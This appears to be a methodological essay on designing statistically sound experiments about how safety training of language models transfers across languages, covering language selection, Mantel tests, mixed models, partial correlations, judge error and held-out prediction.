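A fair test needs more than one base model and more than one test set, because unsafe-answer rates can vary with both. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports results after safety training in high-resource languages only. On one multilingual test, Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe answers to 1.2% of requests and Qwen3-8B to 5.9%. On a second test, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.4%.

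With 17 source languages, two versions of each and three repeats to average out random variation, the design needs 102 training runs per base model. That is a lot, but Idris and colleagues did 816 runs with smaller models.

### Which languages to include

In a typical sample, the languages most like English are also the ones with the most text. The researchers therefore need comparisons in which family, script and resource level come apart:

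| Comparison | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Russian and Belarusian | Branch and script | Amount of text |
| Swahili and Chichewa | Branch and script | Amount of text |
| Turkish and Bashkir | Family | Amount of text and script |
| Persian and Tajik | Most of the grammar and vocabulary | Amount of text and script |
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | The language itself | Script |
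| Faroese and Vietnamese | Script | Faroese is far closer to English, but Vietnamese has far more text |

A language's number of speakers is no substitute for its resource level. According to the figures Ivanova collected, Tajik has 8.4 million native speakers and Yoruba 47 million, but both are in lower resource classes than Belarusian, which has 5.1 million.

Measuring internal similarity first also lets the researchers look for languages whose similarity to English is surprisingly high or low for the amount of text available in them, and include more of those. Selecting languages this way can't bias the result, because the researchers don't yet know how well safety training will transfer.

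### 272 pairs are not 272 observations

Seventeen languages form 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs of source and target, but these are not 272 independent data points, because each language appears in 32 of them. If the model is poor at Latvian, all 32 pairs that include Latvian will probably show weak transfer, and an analysis that treats the pairs as independent will count that one weakness 32 times.

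*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. For each of 17 languages, Rahbar found a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Adding one language's direction while the model processed another language made it prefer the grammatical sentence more strongly than adding a random direction did. This benefit seemed to shrink as the typological distance between the two languages grew (correlation −0.22).

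The *p-value* is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if there is no real relationship. Treating the 272 pairs as independent gave p = 0.0006, which most researchers would accept as strong evidence, but using the 17 languages as the unit of analysis gave p = 0.155, which is almost no evidence.

Rahbar also trained a probe for grammaticality in each language and tested it in the others. Its accuracy fell much more steeply with distance (a correlation of −0.66), and that result easily survived the correction.

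### Permutation tests

Rahbar obtained the second p-value with a *Mantel test*, which works as follows:

1. Put the distances between languages in one table and the transfer results in another, with a row and a column for each language.
2. Calculate the correlation between matching entries.
3. Shuffle the names of the languages in one table, so that whole rows and columns move together, and recalculate the correlation.
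4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

Moving whole rows and columns keeps all the results for Latvian together, whichever name they end up with. It also shows how small the sample is. Four languages have six pairwise distances, which we could arrange in 720 ways if they were independent. But we can arrange four names in only 24 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04.

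A Mantel test still finds false relationships too often when both tables have a structure of their own. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables at 50 places on a map, where nearby places had similar values of each. A test at the 5% level should find a false relationship 5% of the time, but with the strongest spatial structure they tried, the Mantel test found one 25–40% of the time. The *partial* Mantel test, which is supposed to correct for a third table of distances, was hardly better. Shuffling breaks up the clusters within each variable as well as any link between the two, so the shuffled correlations are too weak to be a good baseline.

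Languages have this kind of structure because related and neighbouring languages share many features. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (Roberts, Winters and Chen, 2015) re-examined a claim that people save less money if their language has a distinct future tense. The original analysis had treated languages as independent. Accounting for shared ancestry and geography generally weakened the correlation, and under the strictest tests it was no longer significant.

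Shuffling names only within each family, as Rahbar suggests, would preserve some of this structure. But it requires several languages from each family and can't test whether differences between families matter.

### Mixed models

A *mixed model* deals with the repeated languages more directly, by estimating how good each language is in general as a source and as a target:

$$T_{st} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_{st} + \beta_2 D_{st} + \beta_3 R_t + a_s + b_t + e_{st}$$

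Here $T_{st}$ is the transfer from source language $s$ to target language $t$, $S_{st}$ is their internal similarity, $D_{st}$ is their linguistic distance, and $R_t$ is the amount of text in $t$. The term $a_s$ is how much better or worse than expected $s$ does across all targets, $b_t$ is the same for $t$ across all sources, and $e_{st}$ is the remainder. If similarity helps after accounting for the other terms, $\beta_1$ will be positive.

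Boguraev and colleagues used a model of this form in their study of grammar, adding a term for each language model they tested. They assumed that typological distance matters equally for every language, because they couldn't reliably fit a more flexible version to their data. That assumption can make the results look more certain than they are. For refusal, many values of $T$ will be close to the maximum of 1, so it would be better to model the probability that each reply is a refusal.

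Unlike a single correlation, the mixed model can also test separately whether similarity predicts which languages are good targets in general and whether it predicts which pairs do unusually well. In the experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the general quality of each source and target accounted for about 72% of the variance, which leaves at most 28% for anything specific to a pair. If similarity mostly predicts the general quality of targets, it could still be very useful to developers, but the evidence would consist of 12 or 17 data points, however many pairs there were.

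### Separating similarity from the amount of text

A *partial correlation* measures how strongly two variables are related after removing what a third one can explain. If $x$ is internal similarity, $y$ transfer and $z$ the amount of pretraining text, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose that similarity has a correlation of 0.73 with transfer, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity in mGPT. The other two numbers here are invented: the amount of text has a correlation of 0.70 with transfer and 0.85 with similarity. Then

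$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{0.73 - 0.85 \times 0.70}{\sqrt{(1-0.85^2)(1-0.70^2)}} = \frac{0.135}{0.376} \approx 0.36$$

Controlling for the amount of text removes about half of the correlation, leaving a partial correlation of 0.36. With 17 target languages, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.73, so similarity might add a lot to what the amount of text already predicts, or nothing. A study would need about 32 languages for an observed value of 0.36 to be significant, and about 60 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of that size.

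Choosing languages that make the predictors less correlated would help. When two predictors have a correlation of 0.85, the variance of each estimated effect is 3.6 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, it is only 1.3 times as large. Including languages like Faroese and Vietnamese could therefore improve precision as much as more than doubling the sample.

Even a significant partial correlation can be spurious if the researchers measure the amount of text badly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days and had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat reduced it only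 to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions with the rough ratings, ice cream sales falsely appeared to be linked to drowning independently of temperature. Larger samples make this problem worse because the leftover correlation looks more certain.

Shares of Common Crawl are a rough rating of this kind. Suppose similarity has no effect of its own on transfer, and the true amount of text has a correlation of 0.80 with transfer and 0.85 with similarity. If 70% of the variance in the crawl shares reflects the true amount and the rest is noise, the partial correlation between similarity and transfer, controlling for crawl shares, will be 0.39. This is slightly higher than in the first example, and it is due entirely to the noise in the crawl shares.

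The best solution is to use a base model whose developers have published how many tokens of each language it was trained on. Failing that, researchers can use several proxies in a statistical model that allows for error in each, as Westfall and Yarkoni recommend.

### Errors that grow with distance

Random errors that are equally large in every language mostly hide a relationship. Errors that are larger in languages unlike English can create one.

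An automatic judge that is less accurate in one language can make transfer to that language look weaker than it is. Suppose safety training raises the true refusal rate from 20% to 90% in both English and Yoruba, closing 0.88 of the gap to 100% refusal in each. If the judge labels 90% of English replies correctly but only 75% of Yoruba replies, the measured share will be 0.76 in English and 0.54 in Yoruba.

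Researchers can correct for this if native speakers label a sample of replies in each language. Let $h$ be the share of true refusals that the judge recognises, $f$ the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as refusals, and $m$ the measured refusal rate. The true rate is then

$$r = \frac{m-f}{h-f}$$

In the Yoruba example, $m$ is 0.70 after training, $h$ is 0.75 and $f$ is 0.25, which gives the correct rate of 0.90.

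Such checks are not yet routine. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used language models as judges. It describes widespread reliance on a single judge and too little human checking, even though judges are least consistent in low-resource languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, compared its judge with bilingual people on 5% of the replies. The agreement score was about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent, but it is an average over languages, so it can't be used to correct the judge's results in each language.

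Refusal is a better main outcome than safety, provided that incoherent replies have their own category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judges agreed fairly well across languages on whether a reply about violence was a refusal, but much less well on whether it was safe. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four small models had to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% of the harmless replies that the researchers audited were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model blamed language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer.

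Translation errors also tend to be larger in low-resource languages. Repeating the analysis with only the translations that independent judges consider faithful can show how much these errors affect the result. The same study did this for Igbo, where models were 27.5 points more likely than in English to fetch a web page for a harmful request. The gap was still 23.3 points with only the most reliable translations, so bad translation explained little of it.

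Tokenisation is harder to deal with because splitting text into many small tokens can distort similarity scores, but may also be one of the reasons a model represents a language differently. If it is, controlling for it would remove part of the effect researchers are looking for. *IndicSafe* ran 5,000 prompts in 12 languages through two standard tokenisers and found no unknown tokens, so the languages differed mainly in how finely the text was split. But most of the models it tested use other tokenisers. Researchers should record the number of tokens per word for their own model and report the results with and without it as a predictor.

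Similarity scores can be less reliable for distant languages. In Rahbar's study, the grammar probe's accuracy fell as languages became more distant from the rest of the sample, with a correlation of −0.74. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probe did no better than guessing even when it was trained and tested in the same language, so it can't show whether those languages share anything with English.

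Without those four languages, the correlation between distance and transfer weakened from −0.66 to −0.47. But they were also four of the five most distant languages, and a narrower range of distances would weaken the correlation anyway. Rahbar concludes that the data can't separate the two explanations. A test of safety training should therefore check every probe within its own language first. For other similarity measures, researchers can calculate the score separately on two halves of the sentences and check how well the two scores agree in each language.

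### Predicting languages the researchers haven't seen

A model with 32 layers has 32 similarity scores for every pair of languages. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the 32 scores might amount to only five independent ones. Even then, if similarity has nothing to do with transfer, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five will correlate significantly with it. Trying three measures at each layer raises the chance to 54%. Researchers who pick the best layer after seeing all the results will often report a relationship that doesn't exist.

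Rahbar avoided this by choosing the layer in advance. But the middle layer may be the wrong one, as the different depths of the Bashkir and Tajik refusal signals suggest. A more flexible approach is to choose the layer and the measure using some of the languages, then predict the results for the others.

The researchers should set aside whole languages rather than random pairs. If they set aside random pairs, the prediction could succeed just because the development pairs had already shown that Latvian is a poor target. With 17 languages, they could use 12 to develop the prediction and keep five for the test. That leaves 132 pairs for development and 20 pairs in which both languages are new. The other 120 pairs mix the two groups. Close relatives should also stay on the same side of the split, or the researchers could predict the result for Czech simply from the result for Slovak.

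The fairest measure of success is how much internal similarity improves a prediction based on information developers already have. The test would compare a prediction that uses only the amount of text, linguistic distance and script with one that also uses internal similarity. Similarity is useful if the first prediction misses the true share of headroom by an average of 0.15 and the second by 0.10, but not if both miss by 0.15, however strong its correlation was in the first 12 languages.

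### What developers can do now

Developers can make some use of similarity before this experiment is run. A company that can't test every language at once could start with those that have low similarity to the languages used in safety training, little pretraining text or many tokens per word. If similarity turns out to be a poor predictor, the company has lost little, because it had to test the languages in some order anyway.

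Testing only the most suspicious languages can't show whether the ranking misses failures elsewhere, so a fair test should also include some languages chosen at random from the rest. Even if 20 random languages all pass, more than one in ten of the rest could still be unsafe.

High internal similarity between languages does not justify skipping a safety test. Llama-3.1-8B complied with far more harmful requests in Korean than in English, even though its refusal directions for the two languages are nearly parallel.
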